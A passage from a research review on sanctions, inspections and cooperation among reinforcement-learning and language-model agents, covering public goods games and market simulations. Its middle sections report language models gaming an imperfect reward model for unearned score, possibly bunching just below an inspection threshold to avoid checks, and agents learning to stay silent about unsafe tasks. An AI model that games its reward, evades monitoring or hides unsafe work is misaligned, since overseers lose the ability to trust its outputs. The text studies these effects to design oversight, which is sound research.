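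Zhao and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Helbing and colleagues that also found both gradual and abrupt changes among imitating agents as the sanction or its cost varied, so the jumps do not come from Q-learning. Cooperation spreads among imitators when they copy more successful agents, while each Q-learner works out for itself in which surroundings cooperation is worthwhile.

### Choosing whom to punish and how much

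*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective rule. Before an agent learns to play, it trains a neural network to predict which action by a given peer would hurt its own reward most. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and an action counts as a violation if its probability is above average. The worst action receives the full sanction, and milder violations receive proportionally less. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, agents that contributed nothing received the full sanction, those that contributed 0.1 of their endowment received 79% of the full sanction, and those that contributed 0.2 received 70%.

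The probability of punishing a given peer starts at 1. It then equals the share of past periods in which punishment appeared to work, meaning the peer's violations fell noticeably or were already rare. Each sanction lowers the punisher's payoff, but punishers cannot learn to stop because this rule determines when they punish.

Tang and colleagues first tested the method on five agents in a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. An agent gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution, so if all four peers punish it, each sanction has to exceed only 0.1 to make withholding unprofitable. In the simulations, every agent contributed when each sanction was at least 0.3, even if imposing it cost 1.4. At 0.2, every agent contributed only if the cost was 0.4 or less. In theory the cost should not matter, because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. It may have mattered because these payments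 made the agents' rewards noisier and so harder to learn from.

They then used four games on small grids. In one, agents could give up some of their own reward to clear snow for everyone. In another, a few agents could pick berries in a way that permanently damaged the harvest for the rest. The table shows the group's total reward, excluding reward lost through punishment, for the full method and two reduced versions.

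| Game | Full method | Always punishes violations | Untrained network picks violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin collecting | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunting | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Berry foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Punishing the right actions was essential. Adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference, except against opponents programmed never to change, where it saved the punisher money. The adjustment could also let a violator that held out long enough continue mostly unpunished, because the agent punishes only one violation in nine when eight of the last nine periods count as failures.

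Another limitation is that the definition of a violation covers anything that hurts the punisher. In a shared pool of API credits, an agent that made many necessary calls would hurt its peers as much as one that made as many needless ones.

Tang and colleagues also gave several existing types of learner a punishing action and let them learn how to use it. Ordinary actor-critic agents, which use a policy gradient method that also learns to predict rewards, failed to cooperate in any of the four games. A variant with a separate network for deciding whom to punish also failed, even though that network learned to maximise the whole group's reward from the game, which should have prevented second-order free riding. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from selfish motives and partly from the delay before punishment has an effect. LOLA agents, which anticipate their opponents' next learning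 step, did better in the coin and snow games, as one would expect if delay matters.

### Learning what an incentive will teach

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already addressed this delay, using rewards instead of sanctions. In its method, LIO, each agent has a policy for playing and a separate incentive function that sets how much reward to give other agents for their actions. Training alternates between two steps. First, all agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using both their own rewards from the game and those given by other agents. Then all agents play another episode with the updated policies, and each giver adjusts its incentive function according to how much its own reward has changed.

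The giver calculates the adjustment using the chain rule. It multiplies the payment's effect on the recipient's policy by that policy's effect on the giver's own reward, then subtracts the cost of paying. The product is the benefit that the ordinary update leaves out, which was 0.075 per encounter in the earlier calculation.

"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" tested LIO in a game where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, so the best possible total is 9. Pairs of LIO agents came close to this total because one learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. Ordinary policy gradient agents never found a cooperative solution. Giving them an action that rewards the other agent helped in some of the 20 runs but not in others.

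An LIO agent has to know how its partner learns, or estimate its partner's policy from the partner's actions, observations and rewards. Agents that had to make these estimates still solved the game, but learned more slowly. Agents from different companies would probably not share this data.

The ability to influence others also doesn't make an agent enforce a cooperative rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents both cooperated. But when a LIO agent played against an ordinary policy gradient agent, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected itself.

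Penalties have been harder to get right. In 2021, Schmid and colleagues proposed a method in which agents learn to penalise each other and receive an artificial reward for doing so. Tang and colleagues tested it in their four games, and it performed worse than ordinary actor-critic agents in three. They attribute this to the artificial reward distracting agents from the game itself. Tang and colleagues developed a rival method, so independent tests would be useful.

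### Rewarding agreement with the group

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used a method that does not require access to other agents' internal workings. In their simulations, all agents receive a public record of who sanctioned whom and in what circumstances. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group would sanction, without being told which behaviour counts as a violation. It then receives a small bonus for imposing sanctions that match the prediction and a penalty, usually twice as large, for imposing sanctions that do not.

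In one of two test games, agents harvest red, green and blue berries. Berries grow faster if most of the field has the same colour, so the group has to agree on one. Planting takes time that could be spent eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and turns grey once it has been eating, which makes violations easy to recognise. Agents can sanction each other with a beam that freezes its target, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

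In the berry game, agents without the bonus could also use the beam, but mostly did not agree on a colour. With the bonus, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and agents earned more even after subtracting the losses from sanctions. The number of sanctions stayed about the same, so the improvement probably came from better-aimed sanctions. Earnings also rose in the second game, which involved cleaning up pollution.

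Chance partly determined which norms emerged. Every agent preferred either red or green berries to blue ones, but some groups settled on blue because a few early sanctions favoured it. The bonus strengthened whatever pattern appeared first. A group of agents could learn in the same way to sanction anyone who used too few API credits.

As violations disappeared, the classifier no longer saw examples of them, which made the norm harder to retain. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell, so they froze it partway through training. This preserved the norm but would also prevent agents from adapting if the rule later changed. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves did better than agents without the bonus but worse than agents with access to the public record.

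Tang and colleagues later tested a norm-based method with the same abbreviation, CNM, in their coin game. Both agents learned to punish every action to collect the bonus and hardly gathered any coins. Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Yaman and colleagues for the method, so it may not be the same design. But any bonus for sanctioning can have this effect if it is worth more than the game's own rewards.

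### What made agents sanction

None of these experiments shows agents learning to pay for sanctions when trained only on the game's own rewards. The table lists what the designers added in each case.

| Experiment | What the designers added | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | A net reward for punishing defectors | Agents stopped punishing and defected |
| Zhao and colleagues | A rule that makes cooperators punish | Not tested, since punishing was never a choice |
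| Tang and colleagues | A formula for punishing and a trained network to detect violations | Actor-critic agents that chose when to punish did not cooperate |
| Yang and colleagues | A way to anticipate how rewards change a partner | Agents gave rewards effectively only in some runs |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for sanctioning what the group sanctions | Agents coordinated less and earned less |

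Only LIO agents learned to pay to influence others because it raised their own reward from the game, and they did so by giving rewards, not sanctions. Peer sanctions therefore still require central decisions. Someone has to provide the reward for punishing or write the rule that triggers punishment, and someone has to define a violation unless the operator will accept whatever norm the agents develop. If a violation is defined as "a call the task did not need", judging whether a peer's sanction was justified requires reading the same logs that a central inspector would have read.

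## Frequent small sanctions against rare large ones

A central inspector who reads logs can produce the same expected sanction, qF, with frequent small sanctions or rare large ones. Checking one action in five and taking 5 from each violator it catches gives qF = 1. Checking one in fifty and taking 50 gives the same result with a tenth of the inspections. On Becker's theory the two schemes deter equally, because a violator that cares about its average payoff loses qF on average either way. If violators are risk-averse, as Allingham and Sandmo assumed, the rare large sanction deters more. By this reasoning, an operator should set the sanction as high as possible and save on inspections.

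### How far a larger sanction can replace inspections

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an agency that pays applicants according to what they claim and commits in advance to an inspection probability for each kind of claim. They prove that if the penalty for a false claim rises, the agency can lower that probability in proportion. The same equilibria remain possible and the agency collects the same penalties on average, but it spends less on inspections.

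In one example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4. If the agency inspects a claim with probability q, lying yields 2 − 4q on average and honesty yields 1, so honesty is better once q exceeds 1/4. With a penalty of 8, q has to exceed only 1/8. The agency should stay slightly above these thresholds, because lying and honesty are equally good at the threshold itself, and Das and colleagues assume that applicants then do whatever is worst for the agency. They also prove that the agency does no better by adjusting inspections to the claims that come in than by fixing them in advance, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than the amounts claimed.

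Larger sanctions can make up for rarer inspections only while the agency can collect them. In the earlier four-agent game, deterring a gain of 12 tokens when 2% of actions are inspected (q = 0.02) would take a sanction of more than 600 tokens, but a lone withholder has only 44. Unless the operator can carry debts forward, it has to inspect more than 27% of actions (12/44), or more than 60% if all four agents withhold.

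### What a learning agent sees

The average policy gradient update also depends only on the product qF. But a learning agent learns from individual outcomes, which vary much more when sanctions are rare and large. A sanction of F applied with probability q has variance q(1 − q)F², which is (1 − q)/q when qF = 1. The table compares three schemes with an expected sanction of 1. Withholding gains the agent 0.4, as in the five-agent public goods game, so a violation loses it 0.6 on average in every row.

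| q | F | Variance of the sanction | Chance of no inspection in eight violations | Violations before the loss stands out from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 49 | 85% | about 540 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 66% | about 210 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 17% | about 44 |

The last column gives the number of violations after which the average payoff should lie two standard errors below zero. The column before it matters because language model training often samples several answers, such as eight, to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If inspectors check none of the eight, the update is the same as it would be without inspections.

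The effect of a rare sanction on a gradient learner also depends heavily on when it comes. For the one-parameter agent from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a 50% chance of violating, a sanction of 50 on the first violation cuts that chance to 8%, while a sanction of 5 cuts it to 44%. But at q = 0.02, 13% of agents would get through their first 100 violations without an inspection. By then they violate 79% of the time, and the same sanction of 50 only lowers that to 56%. These differences average out over a long run with small steps, but in a short run with large steps much of the result depends on chance.

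Some training methods also limit the effect of a large sanction. Because PPO caps each update, a sanction of 50 cannot move the action probabilities ten times as far as a sanction of 5. GRPO takes each reward's difference from the group's mean and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is sanctioned and the other seven earn the same reward, the result for the sanctioned answer is −2.6 whether the sanction is 5 or 50. In that case, a larger sanction does not make up for a lower inspection probability.

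Q-learning agents come closer to Becker's prediction because a large sanction affects their estimates for longer. Suppose an agent's estimate for violating has settled at 0.4 and it weights each new payoff by 0.1. After a sanction of 50, it takes 24 unchecked violations for the estimate for violating to rise back above the estimate for complying. After a sanction of 5, it takes three. The larger sanction comes a tenth as often, but its effect lasts about eight times as long.

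Imitators respond least to size. An agent cannot copy a peer with a probability above 1, and a sanction can convert a violator only in a round in which an inspector catches it. At q = 0.02, sanctions can therefore convert at most 2% of violators per round, however large F is, compared with 20% at q = 0.2. What follows from this limit depends on how often compliers copy violators in the meantime:

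- Under the proportional rule that leads to the replicator equation, a larger sanction makes agents less likely to copy a peer over a small payoff difference. Violation therefore declines in all three schemes, but about 11 times more slowly at q = 0.02 than at q = 0.2.
- Under the Fermi rule with a selection intensity of 1, compliers keep copying unsanctioned violators at the same rate. Violation then spreads at q = 0.02 and at q = 0.05, and declines only at q = 0.2.

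Both calculations assume that agents compare payoffs from a single round. If agents compared averages over many rounds, the three schemes would again look alike.

Drivers also seem to learn from being caught. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used several years of speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70%. Higher fines had little additional effect. This suggests that the experience of a sanction can matter more than its size, though the study doesn't compare schemes with the same expected sanction.

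### Equal expected sanctions in language model training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's prediction directly on a language model. Developers often train such models using scores from a second model, called a reward model. These scores are imperfect, so a language model can raise them without writing better answers, for instance by using formatting that earns higher scores. Wang and colleagues use "rent" to mean the part of a score that the answer's quality does not justify. They measured quality by the "gold reward", the average score from two larger reward models.

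Earning too much rent is the violation here. Let z be the ordinary score, z* the gold reward and ρ = z − z* the rent, all measured in standard deviations. With probability q, an inspection replaces the ordinary score with

z* − F · max(0, ρ − τ).

The tolerance τ is the level of rent that only a tenth of answers exceeded before this training began. F is the sanction per unit of rent above τ. Uninspected answers keep their ordinary score.

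Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for 600 updates, each using 64 prompts with eight answers per prompt. They set qF to 1 after short trial runs in which this value closed 44% of the gap in rent between training without inspections and training on the gold reward alone. Inspections feed the gold reward into training, so it could not serve as a neutral test. Instead, two judge models from another family compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before this training. The table shows averages over runs that differed only in their random seeds.

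| Condition | q | F | Runs | Judges preferred the trained model | Share of the score gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0 | – | 3 | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare, large sanctions | 0.02 | 50 | 3 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent, small sanctions | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Inspections without sanctions | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
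| Gold reward only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

The judges' preference for the trained model rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold rise in q (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues decided beforehand that an interval entirely above zero would count in favour of frequency, and that an interval within 3 points of zero would fit Becker's model. The result held for each judge separately.

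They attribute part of it to extreme updates. Their training method, another form of policy gradient, compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven answers to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not scale the difference. The lowest difference was −1.3 without inspections, −7.5 at q = 0.2 and −28.7 at q = 0.02, so a few sanctioned answers dominated the updates. A sanction on one answer also raises the differences for the other seven, even if they contain just as much rent. If the sanctioned answer's reward falls by 28, each of the other differences rises by 4.

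Another possible explanation is that with more inspections, the model learns more often from the gold reward, which is a better guide to quality. In a control at q = 0.05, inspections without sanctions improved on no inspections by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when violators were also sanctioned, so Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence causes most of the effect. But they did not run this control at other values of q. If the benefit of the gold reward grows with q at a decreasing rate, the control and the gold-only runs together imply that it is between 2.6 and 5.6 points at q = 0.2, where the whole improvement was 4.8 points. The gold reward could therefore account for more than half of that improvement, or all of it.

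The three schemes also differed slightly in how much a violator could expect to lose, because a violator whose answer is inspected loses the rent and also incurs the sanction. With qF = 1, each additional unit of rent above the tolerance therefore lowers the expected reward by q, which is 0.02 in the rarest scheme and 0.2 in the most frequent. Becker's theory would predict somewhat more deterrence at q = 0.2.

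The last column of the table fits his prediction better than the judges' verdicts do. Rare large sanctions halved the share of the score gain that was rent, the same effect as at q = 0.05, and the gold reward was nearly the same in both schemes. Only the judges found a clear difference between them, and the runs at q = 0.05 varied more than the others. So rare sanctions seem to have suppressed the violation without making the answers much better, which might be enough for an operator who only wants agents to stay within a budget.

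Two common remedies for rent did worse than no inspections. A penalty on long answers lowered the judges' preference for the trained model to 60.4%, and scoring each answer by the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

All of these inspection results come from one small model trained alone, so it could not exploit peers or benefit from their cooperation. The experiment shows how sampled sanctions affect gradient training, but a population in a social dilemma might respond differently.

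### Random and targeted inspections

Wang and colleagues also tried inspecting the most suspicious answers instead of a random sample. They scored each answer with the main reward model and with a second one built on a different base model, and inspected the answer if the main score was higher by more than a fixed threshold. The threshold flagged 5% of answers at the start, and F was 20. The judges preferred the resulting model 73.1% of the time, 2.3 points more than after random inspections at q = 0.05, but the interval for this difference ran from −1.0 to 5.3.

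Targeting also used more inspections than planned. As the model changed during training, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the inspected share rose to about 8%. Each run produced 307,200 answers, so improvements can be compared per thousand inspections.

| Scheme | Inspections per run | Improvement per thousand inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Random, q = 0.02 | about 6,100 | 0.10 points |
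| Random, q = 0.05 | about 15,400 | 0.28 points |
| Random, q = 0.2 | about 61,400 | 0.08 points |
| Targeted | about 25,000 | 0.26 points |

Random inspections at q = 0.05 and targeted inspections were about equally efficient. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.2 quadrupled the number of inspections but added only another half a point, so most of the benefit of frequent inspections had already appeared at q = 0.05.

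A fixed threshold gives the model a reason to stay just below it, as taxpayers do when a higher rate starts at a certain income. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method from tax research. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of disagreement scores and measured how many more answers fell just below the threshold than the curve predicted. The excess was 3.7% under targeted inspections and 0.1% under random ones, which give the model no threshold to avoid because their probability does not depend on what it writes. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it may be due to chance. Any evasion was also small, since the share of inspected answers rose during training.

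### Concentrating inspections on some agents

An operator with many agents also has to decide which of them to inspect. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) kept the sanction and the total number of inspections constant and changed only which agents the inspector checked. In their game, several agents witness each task, and any witness can stop an unsafe task by reporting it. The whole team earns a reward for every completed task, safe or not. A witness commits a violation by staying silent about an unsafe task, and is sanctioned if an inspector checks that agent.

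The way sanctions are divided between agents matters, as well as their total. For example, two agents might witness an unsafe task that is worth 1 to the team. If each faces an expected sanction of 0.6 for staying silent, the total of 1.2 makes joint reporting better than joint silence. But while its partner stays silent, an agent that reports gives up 1 to avoid a loss of 0.6, so neither reports first. If one agent faces 1.1 and the other 0.1, the total is the same, but the first agent does better by reporting. Its report stops the task, so the second agent gains nothing from silence, and an expected sanction of 0.1 is enough to make it report too.

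Casheekar and Tangirala tested three inspection schemes on teams of 64 agents and 128 tasks. The agents shared neural networks in groups and learned by PPO, and they had already learned to stay silent before the test began. In the first scheme, the inspector concentrated on some groups until they did better by reporting than by staying silent, and relied on their reports to remove the other groups' gain from silence. In the second, it inspected every agent with the same probability. In the third, it made sure that every set of silent agents faced a large enough sanction relative to what the set gained.

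| Whom the inspector checked | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs that learned to report selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on groups in sequence | 57.4% | 22 of 192 |
| Everyone equally | 99.98% | 0 of 192 |
| Balanced across possible sets of silent agents | 99.6% | 0 of 192 |

With four times as many inspections, the difference between the first and third schemes nearly disappeared. Placement therefore matters most when inspections are scarce, and a low average inspection probability may still work if the operator concentrates the inspections. But even the best scheme usually failed. In an earlier set of runs, a typical training batch had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, so the agents usually had no example of the reward for reporting. More frequent inspections would not provide one, because an agent learns from an inspection only that staying silent lost reward.

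### What false alarms cost

Das and colleagues assume that inspections never go wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, drop this assumption. Their agents apply to a firm for something valuable, such as a loan, and can fake part of the application. Inspections catch fakers but also wrongly flag some honest applicants.

Suppose that acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, faking subtracts 0.2, being flagged subtracts 8, and an inspection flags 16% of the honest applicants it checks. Faking stops being worthwhile when the probability of inspection, q, reaches 0.1. Inspecting more often deters nobody else and flags more honest applicants. Above q = 0.78, honest applicants expect to lose more from false alarms than they gain from acceptance, so they stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that if deterring faking is worthwhile at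 all, welfare is highest at the lowest inspection probability that deters it.

Deterrence and the point at which honest applicants leave both depend on qF, so trading frequency for severity at the same qF changes neither. It does change the harm to applicants who are wrongly flagged. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the sanction, so that one loss of 50 is worse than ten losses of 5. If the harm grows with the square of the sanction, the best sanction under the values in their simulation is about 4.8, whatever the gain from faking. A higher gain then calls for more inspections, not a larger sanction. A firm that does not bear this harm prefers the largest sanction allowed, which is 8 in the simulation. For a gain of 0.5, the firm would inspect about 6% of applications, compared with 10% at the best sanction.

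It seems plausible that harm to AI agents grows this way, since an agent that loses a small part of its budget works more slowly, but one that loses everything abandons its task. In the earlier four-agent game with imperfect inspections, a compliant agent's average loss to false alarms was the same at any inspection probability q. But at q = 0.3 the agent is fined 57 tokens about every 33 rounds, while at q = 0.02 it is fined 857 tokens, far more than any agent holds, about once in 500 rounds.

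A large false alarm can also teach an agent to violate. If the one-parameter agent complies half the time and wrongly receives a sanction of 50 for complying, its chance of violating rises from 50% to 92%. A wrongful sanction of 5 raises it only to 56%. Once the agent violates only 1% of the time, the large false alarm has almost no effect, so the danger is greatest early in training.

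## Whether language model agents respond to sanctions

Language model agents with fixed weights are a separate test of sanctions because a sanction can reach them only through their prompts. A prompt can state the penalty for a violation in advance and record earlier sanctions. Neither the replicator equation nor policy gradient describes such an agent, so neither implies that its violations fall as the expected sanction qF rises. The agent might comply as soon as it reads the rules or keep violating them after ten fines.

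### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group whose members can sanction each other or one whose members cannot. Each agent then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6.

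Members of the sanctioning group also receive 20 tokens that they can keep or spend on each other. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the target 1. The agents see the last five rounds, but their labels change every round, so they cannot track a particular peer. The prompts include the rules but no goal.

Agents in this game can make withholding unprofitable by spending a few tokens on punishment. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that withholds everything gains 20(1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. It would lose 18 if each of its six peers spent one token on punishing it.

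| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
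| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than the four conventional models, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort. The high-effort version played only one game, though, as did o1-preview, and it gave 5 tokens or fewer in 30% of its decisions.

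Sanctions probably explain little of the conventional models' cooperation. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, and Llama punished about six times for every hundred rewards. A threat can deter even if no one carries it out, so the researchers also weakened the threat. When a punishment token took 1 from its target instead of 3, deterring an agent that withheld everything would have required 16 tokens instead of 6. Llama's average contribution stayed at about 18.8, and o1-mini's was 6.1.

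In another variation, a multiplier of 2.5 made withholding less attractive, yet o1-mini contributed only 1.4 tokens. Neither model seems to have weighed sanctions against gains as Becker assumed offenders do, though each variation ran only once and o1-mini's behaviour varied a lot between agents and rounds.

o1-mini did mention sanctions when it explained one of its contributions. It was in the sanction-free group at the time, and it noted that this group had no means of enforcing cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. It chose that group 72% of the time. Like the firms in Ogbo and colleagues' model that never sign a commitment, it could not be punished while it stayed outside the scheme. The experiment does not show how much it would have contributed if it had been unable to leave.

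### Punishment that lowered contributions

Teo (2026) removed that choice in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Four copies of a model play together for ten rounds, and each token contributed to the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every member. One condition has no punishment. In the other, agents see what everyone contributed and can then assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. The models are six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model family from Alibaba.

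In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, people contributed 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it. The models' contributions fell slightly with punishment.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
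| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Some of the contrast with people comes from how the models behave without punishment. Without it, people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round, and adding punishment stops this decline. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose a little without punishment, so there was no decline to stop. Contributions still had room to rise, though, since the largest model ended at 8 tokens out of 20.

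The last column shows Teo's account of misdirected punishment. A positive number means that agents received more punishment the more they contributed, which is the opposite of what would deter free riding. People sometimes punish high contributors too, often because free riders take revenge on those who punished them. The models were not taking revenge, since the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next round. Two of the three models that mostly punished high contributors already did so in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The third, the 7-billion-parameter model, started by punishing low contributors.

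Misdirected punishment explains at most part of the result. Contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more than high ones, but its contributions still fell slightly. If the last column counts punishment points, a 32-billion agent gained 0.6 tokens for each token it withheld and lost about 0.75 in extra sanctions, so an agent that cared only about its payoff should have contributed more.

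The agents may not have been told that they were being punished. The prompts that Teo lists for the contribution decision do not mention a punishment stage, and the history in them shows only contributions and earnings. If the punishment condition used the same prompts, they showed a punished agent its lower earnings but not the reason for them. The software also recorded a punishment decision as zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than the data show.

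Teo's broader explanation comes from level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player ignores the others' reasoning, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, a model classifies the game by type, plays at a level that its training associates with that type, and stays at that level whatever happens.

Some of the evidence supports the idea that models respond mainly to what a prompt states outright. When the prompt gave the other players' average contribution, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, much as people do. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the rules set no fixed end to the game. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model cut its contribution at only one of the five randomness settings tested. If the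 idea is right, a sanction stated in the rules should affect models more than one they have to infer from lower earnings.

The sanction's name also affected contributions, but not consistently across models. Teo gave the same sanction four different names. The 14-billion-parameter model ended up contributing 5.9 tokens when the prompt called the sanctions "points" and 10.7 when it called them "punishment". The 7-billion model contributed slightly more under the name "fee" than it did without punishment. Since no name worked best across models, Teo attributes the lower contributions to the economic cost of the sanctions. But changing the name shifted one model's contributions by almost 5 tokens, so a fall of 2 tokens after introducing punishment could easily be due to wording or chance.

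### Strategies written into the prompt

Another way to study sanctions with language models is to give each agent its strategy in advance. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with eight agents based on Llama-3-70B. The agents eat out in two groups of four and split the bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive meal. The prompt gives each agent one of four strategies, taken from a 1992 model by Boyd and Richerson:

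- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- An easy-going cooperator always orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who do not.
- A moralist does the same, and also punishes agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, a program outside the language model compares an agent's payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and may replace the agent's strategy with the peer's. The program uses the Fermi rule, set so that an agent that earned 3 less than its peer switches with 95% probability. Strategies therefore spread by imitation, as in the evolutionary models, and the language model only carries out the strategy in its prompt, which it did without error.

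When the prompts did not specify how much a punishment took away, the language model chose the amounts, and reluctant cooperators took over. When a punishment took 3 or 6 from its target and 1 from the punisher, moralists and cooperator-punishers took over instead. Boyd and Richerson's model predicts this, but each combination of starting strategies and punishment values ran only once, for ten meals with eight agents, so chance could have decided several of these outcomes.

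The number of reluctant cooperators also differs from the number of violators, because reluctant cooperators that have been punished order the cheap meal, as they are prompted to do. The experiment therefore provides evidence about imitation among prompted agents, but not about whether a model without such an instruction would change its behaviour after a sanction.

### A manager who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public goods game in which one of five agents, the manager, can sanction the other four, the workers. The game lasts 20 rounds, with 20 tokens per agent each round and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager sees every contribution, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and up to 10 more on rewards. Each token spent takes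 3 from a worker or gives it 3. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing, so the manager can deter two such workers per round but not four.

Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised the rate to 95%. Qwen Plus agents cooperated in 0% of decisions with neither, 62% with messages alone, and 56% to 76% with a manager, depending on how the group appointed it. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group can reach 100% even if its contributions are small.

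These rates vary a lot between runs. Two of the experiments included groups with neither a manager nor messages. In those groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96% of decisions in one experiment and 55.5% in the other, and DeepSeek V3 cooperated in 64% and 97%, respectively.

Groups of five different models give a fairer comparison, because their members could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, they cooperated in 99–100% of decisions. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five groups that included Qwen and 0.5 points lower in the group that did not. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, these two models contributed almost nothing by the last round. Managers therefore seem to have helped where some members tended to withhold contributions. Each unmanaged group played only two games, so the size of the effect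 is uncertain.

Actual punishment may explain little of the cooperation. In a further test of six model pairings, a manager based on one model oversaw four workers based on another, and no manager punished or rewarded anyone. Qwen workers still contributed something in 91–95% of decisions, more often than they did under Qwen managers. They may have responded to the possibility of punishment or to the manager's messages or contributions. Testing a manager without the power to punish would have helped to separate these explanations.

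Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see a punishment, and counted how often agents contributed much less or more than they had announced. Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so when everyone saw each punishment and the reason for it. When only the target saw the loss, and not who caused it, Grok did so 4.3% of the time and Claude 2.0%. This is consistent with a sanction influencing only the agents whose prompts show it, although differences this small could be due to chance. Qwen's rate was about 21% in both conditions.

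### Fines for dividing a market

The strongest evidence that language model agents respond to sanctions comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two language model agents run competing firms that sell the same two products. This is a Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. In the setup they replicate, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50.

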